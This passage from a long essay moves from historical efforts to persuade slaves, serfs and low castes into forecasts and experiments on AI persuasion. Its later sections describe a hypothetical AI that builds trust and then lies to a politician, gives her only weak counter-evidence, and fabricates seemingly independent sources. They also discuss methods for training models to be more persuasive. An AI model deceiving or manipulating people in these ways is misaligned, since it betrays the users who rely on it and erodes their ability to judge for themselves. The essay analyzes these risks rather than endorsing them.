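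Jones had the most faith in sermons, but he also wanted force to back them. In his 1833 report, he urged planters to maintain strict discipline while giving religious instruction, since the main principle to teach slaves was "subordination". He also asked for more armed men on the roads at night, in a patrol that was "real, not nominal" and would keep slaves "in fear and order". Liberty County had 5,729 Black inhabitants and 1,544 white ones, and twelve or fifteen runaways had been living off its plantations for months that summer.

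### Turning the masters' religion against them

Slaves who stayed for the sermon could also argue with it. In his letter to Philemon, Paul asks him to receive Onesimus as more than a slave, as a beloved brother. Mary Ann Beavis's *The First Christian Slave* quotes Anthony Burns, who escaped from Virginia and whose Baptist church expelled him for running away. Burns reminded the congregation of that verse and told them that God had given him the same right to himself that God gave "the man who stole me". Angell notes that the word "obedience" occurs once in the letter, where it refers to that of Philemon, the slaveholder.

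The book of Exodus did more to undermine the ideology that justified slavery. Slaves compared themselves with the Israelites in Egypt. Albert Raboteau (2024) writes in *Chained bodies, freed souls* that they expected God to act for them as he had for Israel. The comparison also let them talk about freedom in front of white people. On the night before she escaped, Harriet Tubman sang within earshot of her puzzled owner that she was bound for the Promised Land, on the other side of Jordan.

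European peasants had done the same with the doctrines of their own lords. John Ball, a priest whom the Church had repeatedly jailed, preached to the rebels outside London during the English rising of 1381. He took as his text the popular rhyme "When Adam delved and Eve span, who was then the gentleman?" According to Thomas Walsingham, a chronicler who hated Ball, the priest argued that God would have appointed serfs and lords at the creation if he had wanted them. The rebels burned manorial records, which listed who owed what labor to whom, and killed the archbishop of Canterbury. The government executed Ball that July.

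The peasants of southwestern Germany made a more careful case in the Twelve Articles of 1525, which the furrier Sebastian Lotzer and the preacher Christoph Schappeler probably drafted. In the third article they argued that Christ had redeemed everyone with his blood, the shepherd as well as the highest lord, so people should not be anyone's property. They promised to obey the authorities God had set over them, and offered to drop any article that could be shown to contradict Scripture. Martin Luther, whose attacks on the pope had encouraged them, replied that they had confused spiritual freedom with bodily freedom, and that Abraham had owned slaves. The lords' armies killed tens of thousands of peasants, perhaps as many as 100,000.

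Slaves taught Christianity by white pastors sometimes rebelled, although some ministers in the American South assured planters that properly instructed slaves never did. Samuel Sharpe was a Baptist deacon in a white missionary's congregation in Montego Bay, Jamaica, who followed the British debate over abolition in the newspapers. He told other slaves that the Bible gave whites no more right to own Blacks than Blacks had to own whites, and that nobody could serve two masters. In the last days of 1831 he organized what he seems to have meant as a strike, with slaves refusing to return to work after Christmas unless they were paid. It became the largest revolt in Jamaica's history. Rebels burned plantations across the west of the island and killed about fourteen whites. The authorities executed more than three hundred people, including Sharpe. In August 1833, the British Parliament passed the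 act abolishing slavery.

India's low castes left stories rather than manifestos. The missionary George Briggs recorded one told by the Chamars, a caste of leather workers, in *The Chamars* (1920). Some Brahmin brothers found a cow struggling in quicksand and sent the youngest to rescue it. The cow drowned before he reached it, and his brothers made him drag the carcass away, then expelled him for touching it. In the story, the Chamars are his descendants. The official account treats low birth as punishment for a person's own past sins, but here the Chamars come from the highest caste and lost their rank because their ancestor obeyed relatives who then cheated him.

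The anthropologist Robert Deliège, who compared many such myths in the 1990s, noticed that they don't attack caste itself. The teller denies that his own people deserve to be at the bottom, but seldom denies that somebody does. Another anthropologist, Michael Moffatt, found that untouchables in a Tamil village ranked one another much as the higher castes ranked everybody, which he took as a sign that they shared the system's values. This is better evidence of acceptance than Scott's theory would suggest, though people may accept the idea of a hierarchy while rejecting their own place in it.

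Rebels and storytellers are also a selected group. Most English villages sent nobody to hear John Ball, and their silence can be read in all the ways already described. But the rebels do show that anyone who taught serfs or slaves that God cared about justice also gave them an argument against their masters.

### Counting whippings

If force kept slaves at work, it should be possible to measure the force. In *Time on the Cross* (1974), the economists Robert Fogel and Stanley Engerman tried to do so with a list of punishments that Bennet Barrow, a Louisiana cotton planter, kept for about two years in the early 1840s. They counted 160 whippings among about 120 field hands:

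160 ÷ (120 × 2) ≈ 0.7 whippings per hand per year.

They added that about half the hands were not whipped at all. They concluded that historians had exaggerated how much planters relied on whipping, and that planters got much of their work done through rewards such as bonuses, better jobs and plots of land.

In *Slavery and the Numbers Game* (1975), the historian Herbert Gutman used the same list to calculate how often whippings took place. Over the two years, Barrow had somebody whipped about every four and a half days. Gutman also found that Barrow owned about 130 slaves at the time, not the 200 Fogel and Engerman had assumed, so there were fewer field hands and more whippings per hand.

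Gutman's best argument is that the average rate of a punishment doesn't show how much it affects behavior. He noted that mobs lynched about 127 Black Americans a year in the 1890s, out of a population of at least six million, so the yearly risk to any one person was about 1 in 47,000. Nobody would conclude from this that lynching had little effect on how Black Southerners behaved. People who watch a punishment also learn from it. A hand on Barrow's plantation who was never whipped would still have known about dozens of whippings a year.

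Even a low rate of punishment would not have shown that slaves accepted their position, because a threat that works perfectly never has to be carried out. Rewards are no better as evidence of belief, since a man who picks more cotton for a bonus hasn't conceded anybody's right to own him. Fogel and Engerman did suggest that many slaves had taken on their masters' work ethic, but a list of punishments can't show that. The two sides disagreed about how much force and how much reward kept slaves producing cotton, and the planters' opinions about their own duties hardly figured in either explanation.

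### Psychological tests of acceptance

Psychologists can question living members of low-ranking groups. In a study published in 1947, Kenneth and Mamie Clark showed a white doll and a brown doll to 253 Black children aged three to seven, some in segregated schools in Arkansas and others in mixed schools in Massachusetts. About two thirds preferred to play with the white doll, and 59% picked the brown one as the doll that "looks bad". The Supreme Court cited Kenneth Clark's work when it ruled against segregated schools in 1954. Many readers took the experiments as proof that Black Americans had absorbed whites' low opinion of them.

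Later studies of self-esteem point the other way. Bernadette Gray-Little and Adam Hafdahl (2000) pooled 261 comparisons and found that Black Americans rated their own worth slightly higher than white Americans did, by about 0.15 standard deviations. Jean Twenge and Jennifer Crocker (2002) found a difference of 0.19 in a larger set of comparisons. One explanation is that people who know about prejudice can blame it, rather than themselves, for bad treatment.

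This doesn't refute the Clarks. Twenge and Crocker found that the Black advantage did not appear until the 1980s, so the civil rights movement may have changed Black Americans' self-esteem after the Clarks' study. Preferring one doll to another is also different from rating oneself. Even low self-esteem would not show acceptance, since a person can feel worthless and still think the government illegitimate.

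System justification theory addresses legitimacy more directly. John Jost and Mahzarin Banaji proposed it in 1994, arguing that people psychologically need to see the social order they live under as fair, even when it harms them. Jost and colleagues later predicted from this that the people worst off will sometimes defend the system most strongly, because they have the most discomfort to explain away. In 2003 they reported American survey data that seemed to support the prediction. For example, people with low incomes were more willing to let the government restrict criticism of itself.

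Mark Brandt tested the prediction in 2013 on three collections of surveys, two from the United States and one international, with roughly 150,000 respondents. He compared trust in government and other institutions across income, education, social class, race and gender. In most comparisons the disadvantaged did not trust the system more, and in several they trusted it less. In 2020 Brandt and a large group of colleagues published new data from 12,788 people in 30 countries. People who placed themselves higher on the social ladder saw the system as more legitimate. The researchers tested eight conditions that might reverse this pattern, and none did.

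Jost has replied that his theory has only ever required the poor to support the system more than their interests would predict, not always more than the rich do. Brandt's results do not refute this weaker claim, but it is harder to test because researchers must decide how much support a poor person's interests would justify. The results do count against the idea that hardship itself makes people believe in whoever is in charge. They are weaker evidence about slavery, since most of the respondents could vote, change jobs and complain.

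### Why persuasion fell short

Hugo Mercier, a French cognitive scientist, draws on much of this history in *Not Born Yesterday* (2020) to argue that people are much less gullible than both their rulers and their rulers' critics suppose. They check whether what they are told fits what they already believe, whether the reasons are good, and whether the speaker knows the subject and has their interests at heart. A doctrine that the poor should work harder for less fails several of these checks. On Mercier's account, the poor may well adopt the parts of an official religion that require little sacrifice, and ignore or evade the parts that require a lot. Medieval peasants who believed in God still cheated on the tithe, the tenth of the harvest they owed the Church. Jones's listeners gave up their charms, or at least let him tell them to, but still believed they had a right to run away.

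Mercier's checks may explain why particular messages failed. Their most obvious weakness was that the speaker stood to gain, which listeners could see without much education. Some of Jones's listeners objected to him because he was a master, and said that "his people have to work as well as we." A minister in another district, where planters paid for the missions on their own land, wrote to Jones that slaves regarded the preacher as someone "hired to attend to this thing."

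Slaves could also compare what was preached to them with how they were treated. Jones knew this, and told planters that unless they improved their slaves' housing, food and clothing, "we shall practically deny what we preach." He had pledged never to break up a nuclear family. He kept to the wording of that pledge, but he sold a family to buyers in New Orleans, separating it from its grown children and grandparents.

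Jones also had too many people to teach individually. In 1833 he was one missionary to nearly five thousand people. Ten years later he was still teaching whole schools at once, and regretted that he couldn't question every child. A class of a hundred got the same answers to memorize. A man whose wife lived in the next cabin heard the same words about running away as a man whose wife had been sold to Alabama, and Jones had no chance to learn how either would have replied.

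The rulers' texts also contained more than the rulers wanted. The Bible includes both instructions for servants to obey and the story of the flight from Egypt. The editors of the Slave Bible cut that story, but this worked only until someone met a person who had read the full text. Georgia's ban on teaching slaves to read protected the masters' interpretation, but other interpretations still spread through songs and stories. Christianity grew faster among African Americans after emancipation, when Black Southerners could run their own churches without masters supervising them. According to Case, the share of African Americans who were active Christians rose from an estimated 17% in 1860 to 42% in 1900.

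Finally, the ruled talked to one another. After the sermon on Onesimus there was "no small stir" among the listeners, and what they said to each other probably shaped their opinion of it more than the sermon did. Even when an owner filled Sunday morning with instruction, slaves had the evenings in the quarters mostly to themselves. In his 1842 book Jones complained that they were "one thing before the whites, and another before their own color."

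### What persuasion did achieve

The effort still benefited the rulers, first by strengthening their own confidence. Jones's 1833 report lists among his successes that some planters now felt a duty toward their slaves' souls and thought better of Africans' character. He had made more visible progress with the masters than in persuading slaves that they had a duty to obey, as Abercrombie, Hill and Turner would have expected. Slaveholders who believed that God approved of them would be less likely to free their slaves and more willing to fight for slavery.

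Persuasion also worked better on slaves who had something to lose. Starobin estimates that house servants, artisans and the drivers who supervised field gangs made up perhaps 5% or 10% of the slave population. Owners gave them better food and clothing and taught house servants from childhood that they ranked above field hands. Some of them informed on planned risings. It is hard to tell how much of this loyalty came from belief and how much from the extra food. Starobin says that masters never fully won over even this group, and that artisans and preachers supplied most of the leaders of resistance. But an owner who could trust even one slave in twenty had an informant among the others.

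The official doctrine was useful to rulers even when nobody believed it, because people had to act as if they did. The economist Timur Kuran argues in *Private Truths, Public Lies* (1995) that when people hide their opposition, each of them sees a crowd of apparent supporters and concludes that speaking up would be dangerous and lonely. Private talk within a family or a slave quarter only partly solves this, because it reveals what the neighbors think but not what people in the next county think. Kuran's main example is Eastern Europe, where communist governments that had looked secure for decades fell within months in 1989, once street protests had grown large enough to show people how many others shared their opposition.

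## Two forecasts of what AI persuasion would change

Charles Colcock Jones had nearly five thousand people to teach and could talk privately with only a few of them. An AI could talk with each of them daily and remember what they said. Some writers expect AI to succeed where masters and bishops mostly failed, because it would remove the obstacles they faced. Others think it would face the same obstacles. Most of these writers are discussing elections, advertising or government officials rather than a workforce under an AI government, so not all of their arguments apply here.

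### A private sermon for everyone

A company that hires a celebrity can't film a separate advertisement for each customer. Burtell and Woodside (2023) point out in *Artificial Influence* that a chatbot can tailor its message to each person. They imagine someone who has just watched a political debate and is discussing it with a chatbot companion. The companion asks what she thought, then steers the conversation toward doubts about one of the candidates, choosing the doubts to suit her.

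Jones taught everyone the same lesson. An AI that had its listeners' histories could at least avoid telling a man whose wife had been sold that masters were kind.

Burtell and Woodside also expect AI to have more stamina than people. It can draft many replies and send the one most likely to work, like a politician with a team of speechwriters for every sentence. It can also keep talking to people whom human persuaders find too unpleasant to bother with. A doctor who wants a patient to exercise may not see him again for months, but an AI could check on him as often as was useful.

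None of this requires the AI to be a better persuader than Jones. Spouses and close friends probably influence people more than any broadcaster does, but no ruler could assign a full-time friend to each subject. If an AI could do that, it might have far more effect than the missionaries did, even if it were no more eloquent.

### Learning what works

Daniel Kokotajlo, who later led the AI 2027 forecast, thinks AI could also become more skillful than human persuaders. In *Persuasion Tools*, written for the Center on Long-Term Risk in 2020, he argues that many persuasive strategies go unused because nobody has had enough data to refine them. In his invented example, software with access to millions of conversations finds that people of a certain type get flustered when asked to defend a particular prejudice. If the software then responds sympathetically and changes the subject, half of them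 go along with a related argument the following week, compared with 10% otherwise. A human canvasser could hardly discover this, because she would meet too few such people and rarely learn what they thought a week later.

Kokotajlo adds that earlier propagandists learned slowly, if at all, from feedback that was late and hard to interpret. Jones got unusually clear feedback when half his listeners walked out, but only on one sermon. An AI could have tried fifty versions of that sermon, each on a hundred of his five thousand people, and learned by evening which version made the fewest people leave, and perhaps that none of them worked.

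Even a small gain in skill could matter if people pass a message on. Kokotajlo's figure is a message that spreads 10% better than before. If each round of hearers recruits 10% more new hearers than a rival message would, then after ten rounds the better message is reaching

1.1¹⁰ ≈ 2.6

times as many new people per round, provided there are still enough people who haven't heard it.

His forecast is more cautious than his examples. He expected both the tools and people's defenses to improve gradually, making public reasoning somewhat worse but not drastically worse. He gave a 5% chance that persuasion tools would matter more than AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals that people intend. He also imagined many rival ideologies, each with its own tools, and expected the larger ones to gain an advantage because they would have more money and data, leaving fewer and stronger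 ideologies. The extreme case of this trend would be a ruling AI without rivals.

### Trust earned by being useful

More and better sermons would not have solved the preachers' worst problem, which was that slaves could see who gained from their obedience. The essay *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations* (2026) describes a way around this problem. It argues that people should picture a persuasive AI as an adviser who has been right for years, rather than as a salesman.

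In the essay's main example, a politician ignores an AI's warning about an infrastructure bill. Her state then has to spend $40 million on emergency repairs, her approval rating collapses, and the AI spends hours helping her recover. She learns to listen to it. Later the AI tells her that a longtime adviser is secretly undermining her. This is false, but the AI says it in the same helpful tone it used for surprising claims that turned out to be true. When she asks for the opposing evidence, the AI gives her the weakest it can find.

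The essay assumes that AI systems outperform people at every job that can be done remotely, and it assumes the worst about their motives. These systems would only need to make claims that are somewhat surprising and difficult to check; the essay doesn't claim that they could convince anyone that 1 + 1 = 3. An official who insisted on verifying everything would work more slowly than a rival who trusted the AI, and might lose her job to him.

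One reader objected in the comments that human technical advisers are often biased too, and that democracies have survived them. The reader thought the essay described a temptation to defer to a competent adviser, which has little to do with skill at persuasion. The reply was that an AI would advise far more decision makers than any human adviser and would control much more of what they read.

The objection matters more for an AI trying to get people to accept its rule. Years of good wiring advice may not convince an electrician that the AI should run the country. When the AI argues for its own right to govern, its self-interest is as obvious as Jones's was. Trust earned through usefulness would probably help it most with factual claims, such as how much food is in the warehouses or who caused the last power cut. Being believed on such matters could still help a ruler a lot.

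An AI might not need to hide its interest. Binder (2026), in *Persuasion as Market Making*, argues that the easiest way to convince people that something is in their interest is for it to be true. He compares a persuader to a market maker, a trader who is always ready to buy or sell shares and keeps the small difference between the two prices. The trader profits, and the buyers and sellers also gain because they don't have to wait for each other. An AI could be extremely good at finding actions that benefit both itself and the person it is talking to, and then it would only have to present true evidence. Binder thinks this sets a lower bound on how persuasive AI could be, and that for an intelligent enough system this bound would be well above human ability.

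This would close the gap between what masters preached and how they treated people, since the AI would have to treat people well for the evidence to be true. But it applies only to things that are good for the worker, and building her own replacement may not be good for her.

### Shaping what other people say

Slaves could talk a sermon over afterward and meet people who knew the parts of the Bible it left out. The 2026 essay suggests that an AI could interfere with both. In its example, the politician's chief of staff mentions that the disloyal adviser has hardly been at work, a think tank publishes graphs showing that his advice has been poor, and constituents write in to demand action on an issue he told her to ignore. She seems to have half a dozen independent sources, but they all lead back to the same AI, which helped write the think tank's report and produced some of the letters.

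The essay adds that an AI selecting and summarizing what people read can leave out the other side or describe it unfairly. The editors of the Slave Bible had to make the same cuts for every reader, but an AI could make different cuts for each one and explain away a missing chapter as soon as someone asked about it.

A ruling class could also use AI to mislead people about how popular its rule was. Burtell and Woodside note that people are bad at judging what others think and tend to adopt the views of those around them. Governments already exploit this tendency. The Chinese government is thought to enlist people to post favorable comments online, and AI would make this much cheaper. In *Why I worry about superhuman AI persuasion* (2026), Linch, who writes for the research organization Forethought, counts changing what people think others believe as a form of persuasion. Such beliefs can become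 true because people act on them. For example, a general who thinks all the other generals support a coup has a good reason to support it too.

This ability might help a ruler most, because it works even if nobody thinks the ruler is legitimate. Timur Kuran believes the communist governments of Eastern Europe kept each opponent thinking he was nearly alone. If an AI could do the same, people would acquiesce to a ruler they didn't accept, and the ruler might not need their acceptance.

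### Years of contact, or a few good recruits

Jones saw most of his listeners for about an hour on Sundays. In his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, Dario Amodei considers what AI could do with far more time. Amodei is the chief executive of Anthropic, which makes Claude. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO warns democracies must protect themselves from their own AI*, he lists four technologies that autocracies could use against their own citizens, including personalized propaganda that continues for years. The others include mass surveillance and swarms of autonomous weapons, so he expects such a government to use force as well.

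Amodei extends the warning to companies like his own, though he admits this is awkward for a chief executive to say. In a passage quoted in Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), he writes that these companies could use their products to "brainwash their massive consumer user base", which in some cases means hundreds of millions of people.

People already form long relationships with chatbots. Burtell and Woodside report that Xiaoice, Microsoft's companion chatbot for the Chinese market, had 660 million users between 2014 and 2020, and that some of them suspected a real person was behind it. Burtell and Woodside worry that a company could build this kind of trust and later use it to persuade people. Children might be even easier to persuade. An AI tutor would have the compulsory audience that Althusser saw in schools, but it would talk to each child individually.

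Other people who worry about AI persuasion think mass conversion is unnecessary. An AI only slightly better than the best human persuaders could attach itself to several ambitious politicians, drop the ones who failed and help the others take power. Lenin and Napoleon took over large countries with human abilities and the help of a crisis. Linch's central examples of superhuman persuasion are AIs substantially better at politics than Bill Clinton, or at founding a religious movement than Muhammad. He likewise says it wouldn't require hypnosis or irresistible arguments.

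But Lenin set up a secret police within weeks of taking power, which suggests that his talent for winning over followers didn't extend to everyone else. Recruiting a few leaders or guards might explain how an AI came to rule, but not how it would get tens of millions of miners and truck drivers to accept its rule.

### Why listeners might still refuse

Hugo Mercier's explanation of why people discount speakers who have something to gain does not depend on how the message reaches them. In a 2024 interview with the careers organization 80,000 Hours, he cited both conservatives who feared that voters would follow any demagogue and leftists who believed in the dominant ideology thesis as examples of thinkers who exaggerated human gullibility.

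His argument against both comes from evolution. Communication survives only if speakers and listeners both gain from it on average, because listeners who regularly lost by listening would evolve to stop. Some gazelles jump when wild dogs approach, and the dogs can trust this as a sign of fitness because a sick or old gazelle couldn't do it. A fetus has no reliable way to show its mother how much food it needs. It produces large amounts of hormones to get more food, she produces large amounts to resist, and she ends up giving about as much as she would have anyway.

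An AI that tells people to accept its rule is in the same position as the fetus. It would want them to accept whether or not that was good for them, so they learn nothing from its message, however often it repeats it.

The best reply is that advice can benefit people "on average" and still include a lie that matters. If an assistant gives good advice 999 times and lies once, its user is still far better off than if she had never listened, so she has no reason to stop. Yet that one lie may be what mattered for the AI's goals. The 2026 essay similarly argues that an AI would need to succeed only on particular decisions, while people would have to be on guard all the time. In Traditions of Conflict's *Book Review* of *Not Born Yesterday*, the reviewer agrees that people are discerning but doubts that this makes deception rare or unsuccessful.

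Mercier's own account suggests another way AI might persuade people. He thinks people are stubborn about what they hear from the mass media partly because they often can't tell where it comes from and can't argue back. They can argue with friends and colleagues, and in those conversations they mostly change their minds when they should. People can argue with a chatbot too, so they may consider what it says when they would dismiss a sermon or a poster. On Mercier's view, this should help mainly when the chatbot has good arguments. A worker who asks it why she should work longer for smaller rations can keep asking, and a bad answer may look worse each time.

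Mercier accepts that modern life differs from the conditions in which people's defenses evolved, but thinks the damage is limited. He draws a comparison with diet. People are surrounded by cheap calories, yet even most overweight people eat only about 10% more than they need. He also says that people who believe conspiracy theories have usually heard the correct account and rejected it, so trusting too little is the more common mistake. This is reassuring about countries where the correct account is available, but a ruler who controlled every source of news could make sure that nobody heard it.

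Burtell and Woodside mostly expect AI to persuade well, but they give some reasons why it might do worse than a person. It has no body, and people decide whom to trust partly by watching faces and gestures. It also has no firsthand experience, so its opinion of a restaurant is worth less than a diner's. An AI that praised workers' rations would have the same problem, since it has never eaten them. People may also distrust an AI because they distrust whoever controls it, and it is unclear whether they will privately conform to a machine as they do to a group.

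### Getting a hearing

In *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet* (2026), Felix Simon, who studies the social effects of AI at Oxford, grants that AI can persuade people who sit down and talk to it, but he calls this the easy part. Getting someone's attention is difficult, and changing a view she already holds is more difficult still. The medieval Church had trouble getting the attention of the poor who stayed away from sermons, and better sermons would not have brought them in. If AI makes persuasive messages easy to produce, attention might even become scarcer, because every campaign, shop and charity could send tailored messages to the same people, who would have no more time to read them.

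Those who fear AI persuasion can reply that assistants don't have to compete for attention, since people come to them for help. A ruling AI could also deliver its messages through the same earpiece as the day's instructions. But a ruler can more easily make people hear a message than think about it. Ministers who preached to slaves found that even a captive audience could walk out or fall asleep.

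Simon is making a prediction about obstacles. In *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, Karthik Tadepalli (2026) argues from evidence that is already available. If AI were as persuasive in the world as it is in experiments, political parties and intelligence agencies would be using it successfully. Tadepalli looked for signs of this and found almost none.

American campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated advertisements before the November 2026 midterm elections. Republicans did about 90% of the spending and lost badly. They also did worse than the polls had predicted, by about four points in key races, whereas widespread late persuasion should have made them do better. One campaign that used chatbots to send text messages got answers from 1.7% of the voters it targeted, and 10–20% of those who answered, or about two or three of every thousand voters targeted, stayed in the conversation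 for an hour or more.

Foreign propaganda did no better. OpenAI's first report on the use of its models for covert influence described five operations, and none scored above 2 on a six-point scale of how far such campaigns spread. Many had ChatGPT write replies to their own posts because nobody else replied. Tadepalli also doubts that hundreds of fake accounts arguing for Nvidia's right to sell chips to China changed anyone's mind.

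Some of this evidence is weaker than it looks. Polls miss for many reasons, and Republicans might have lost by more without the advertisements. Most of the money bought ordinary one-way advertising that happened to be made with AI, so it provides little evidence about conversation. The text messages are a better test, and they support Simon, since nearly everyone ignored them. Still, a few people spent an hour with a campaign's chatbot, which is surprising.

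The first side can also say that Tadepalli has been looking at persuasion by strangers. A campaign or an anonymous account has to get the attention of people who have no reason to trust it and who hear from its opponents the same day. Tadepalli sets aside the case of an AI that controls a platform and decides what its users see, which is closer to a ruler's position. Covert persuasion by a trusted assistant might also leave few visible traces, but this reply should be used sparingly because, like Scott's theory of the hidden transcript, it is hard to disprove.

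Linch (2026), in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, takes a position between the two sides, placing AI's overall persuasive ability between that of an ordinary person and that of an average professional, such as a salesman or a diplomat. He gives the lack of visible effects more weight than the experiments, but suspects that the experiments understate what the models can do, partly because ethical rules limit what researchers can let them try. He has since added that industries that depend on persuasion have adopted AI at about the usual rate for office work, and much more slowly than software engineers have. Sales companies would presumably have adopted it faster if AI were already much better at selling than their staff.

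### Where the forecasts part

An AI that got a fair hearing might change someone's opinion without changing their attitude. Burtell and Woodside borrow this distinction from the psychologist Carl Hovland and his colleagues, who defined an opinion as a person's usual answer to a question and an attitude as an inclination to approach or avoid something. They think changes in attitude are more dangerous because attitudes are closer to what people do. A worker might tell a survey that the AI governs well and still go on loosening bolts. People who expect AI persuasion to work would answer that an AI needn't change anyone permanently, since it could repeat the message every morning. Skeptics would expect people to tire of the message as they tire of advertisements.

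The two forecasts disagree on four points that evidence could help settle. The first is how strongly a conversation with an AI persuades people, and whether tailoring it to what the AI knows about them makes it more persuasive. The second is exposure, since an argument has no effect on people who never hear it or don't pay attention. The third is the lasting effect on conduct, which matters more to a ruler than what people say just after a conversation. The fourth is trust under a monopoly of information, when the same AI delivers both the calls for obedience and the news, and people have little to check it against except their own rations and what they can still say to each other.

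## How persuasive AI is in conversation, and whether tailoring helps

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments, including the British one described in Jack Clark's newsletter, in which people discussed policy by text with either an AI or a human persuader. The experiments ran between October 2025 and May 2026 and produced 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. They are the best evidence so far on how AI compares with skilled human persuaders. Three measured attitudes, and the fourth measured donations to charity, where AI also did better.

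The conversations in the attitude experiments typically lasted about 14 minutes, and nobody told the volunteers whether their partner was human. The AI was one of several leading models of the time, such as Claude Opus 4.6 or GPT-5.4, instructed to rely on facts and evidence. A comparison group chatted with ChatGPT about something unrelated to politics, so the results show how much each persuader changed people's attitudes as well as which changed them more.

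The researchers sought strong human opponents. They started with random members of the public, then held a four-round persuasion tournament with 1,154 entrants and invited back roughly the top tenth. They also hired 19 professional canvassers from a fundraising firm, who had typically had about 10,000 canvassing conversations each, and 56 elite debaters, including four world champions. The debaters chose which policies to argue for and did about eight hours of paid research. The best debater could win £1,000.

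| Human persuaders | Their persuasive effect (points) | The AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top tournament performers | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |

The AI moved people by about 13 points on average. Its lead over the debaters was larger than the debaters' lead over random members of the public. Hackenburg and colleagues also estimated an effect for each of 275 human persuaders and, after allowing for chance, found nobody who beat the AI's average. Among people who initially opposed a policy, 48% supported it after talking with the AI, compared with 24–34% after talking with the different groups of humans.

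That is a large effect for a quarter of an hour, but someone who starts at 20 and moves 13 points is still opposed. The policies were also ordinary, and the AI had nothing to gain from them. Jones's listeners knew that he owned slaves, whereas these volunteers knew nothing about their partner. Human persuaders might do better than the strangers in these experiments if people already trusted them, if they spoke in person, or if they could paste in prepared answers, which the researchers did not allow.

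### Speed and length

The debaters took about a minute and a half to write a reply of about 54 words, while the AI wrote 294 words in less than a second. The researchers tested how much this difference mattered by coaching the debaters and by slowing down the AI.

43 of the debaters returned for eight hours of coaching with a training tool. They could practice against the AI that had beaten them, see how much each of their earlier conversations had changed the other person's view, and read what the AI would have said in their place. Afterward they wrote longer messages and made about 50% more factual claims, but their persuasive effect rose by only 1 point, which could be due to chance. The gap between them and the AI in the same experiment shrank from 6.0 points before coaching to 4.1 after it.

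The researchers then limited some of the AIs to about 55 words per reply and delayed each reply by about 92 seconds. Their lead over the coached debaters disappeared, with an estimated difference of 0.0 points and a margin of error of about 1.7 points.

If the AI had won because it understood people better than a champion debater does, or had a better sense of which words would move them, it should have kept some of its lead when slowed to human speed. Greater patience doesn't explain its win either, since the slowed AI kept people talking for as many exchanges as the fast one.

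Hackenburg and colleagues think the AI won by supplying more information. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation at full speed, such as a statistic or the result of a trial abroad, and about 12 when slowed. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect. People who talked with the slowed AI also rated its arguments as weaker and said they had learned less, by nearly 12 points on each question. They rated how well it understood them about 7 points lower.

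The number of claims probably isn't the whole explanation. The experiment varied speed and length together, which changed the number of claims along with anything else that fits only in a longer message. Coaching also led human debaters to make about 1.6 more claims per conversation, a 54% increase, which implies they made between four and five. The slowed AI made more than twice as many claims as the coached debaters but did no better. Each of the debaters' claims must have been more persuasive, or they must have had some other advantage that made up for making fewer.

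It is also unclear why making more claims is more persuasive. Each claim might add a little, a large number might make the case look strong, or a longer list might be more likely to include the one argument that convinces a particular person. Jones had to choose a few points for each sermon, but an AI can try dozens of arguments in a quarter of an hour. If the last explanation is right, the AI therefore has less need to know its listener.

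Inaccurate claims were associated with persuasion about as strongly as accurate ones, and people who heard more of them were hardly any more likely to say that their partner had made things up. This counts against Hugo Mercier's view that people are good at checking what they hear, at least when the facts are outside their own experience. Few people know offhand what a rent control policy did in another country, but a worker could more easily judge a claim about her own rations.

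### Training an AI to persuade

Burtell and Woodside predicted that an AI could draft many replies and send the one most likely to work. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues tested this idea in an earlier study, *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (*Science*, December 2025). It covered 19 models and 707 political issues, again with British adults and a scale from 0 to 100.

The abstract of *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence* reported 76,977 participants. According to a February 2026 correction, this was the number of responses, and some people had given more than one. The number of people was 42,357, according to a reader's notes on the paper. The experiment is still very large, though repeated answers from the same person carry somewhat less information than answers from different people.

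The researchers took 56,283 conversations in which an AI had tried to persuade someone, and used them to train a second AI to predict how much a conversation would shift the person's view. In new conversations, the persuading AI drafted at least 12 versions of each reply, and the second AI picked the one it predicted would be most persuasive. This added 2.3 points to the 7.3-point effect of the freely downloadable models in the study. One of these models was small enough to run on a laptop, and the procedure raised its effect from about 6 points to about 9, roughly level with a version of GPT-4o. Training of this kind increased persuasiveness by as much as 51%.

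The same method added only about 0.6 points to the leading commercial models, perhaps because their 12 drafts were too similar for the choice among them to matter. Daniel Kokotajlo imagined software that discovered tricks no human canvasser would find. The actual software did learn something useful from tens of thousands of conversations, but it seems to have learned mostly to prefer replies with more facts. It had far less data than a company with hundreds of millions of users could collect, so a bigger attempt might find more.

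Persuasiveness also depended on the instructions the models were given. The researchers tested eight, including a basic one that said only "Be as persuasive as you can." Telling a model to concentrate on facts and evidence raised its effect from 8.3 to 10.6 points, or by 27%. Telling it to recast the argument in terms of the listener's moral values, or to draw out the listener's experiences without judging them, worked less well than the basic instruction, though both methods have a good reputation among political psychologists.

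Larger models were more persuasive, by about 1.6 points for every tenfold increase in the computing power used to train them. But two versions of GPT-4o that OpenAI released about seven months apart differed by 3.5 points, more than the researchers would expect from a hundredfold increase in computing power. Persuasiveness can therefore jump because a company changed the final stage of a model's training, whether or not it meant to make the model more persuasive.

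Accuracy fell as persuasion rose. When the newer GPT-4o was told to use facts, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. The most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions had an estimated effect of 15.9 points, or 26.1 among people who initially disagreed, and about 30% of the claims it produced were inaccurate. The false claims seem to be a by-product of making so many claims. When the researchers told one model to invent information, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive.

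A ruler might not mind the errors, but they would be a risk. If an AI made 20 or 30 claims to each worker every day, and nearly a third were false, workers could compare what they had been told and might notice the errors.

### Candidates, ballot measures and campaign ads

People are harder to persuade on questions they have already decided. In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin et al., 2025), AIs argued for one of the two leading candidates in the 2024 American presidential election and in the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland. In the United States, an AI arguing for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters about 4 points toward her on a 100-point scale, and one arguing for Donald Trump moved likely Harris voters about 1.5 points toward him. In Canada and Poland, the AIs moved opposing voters by about 10 points.

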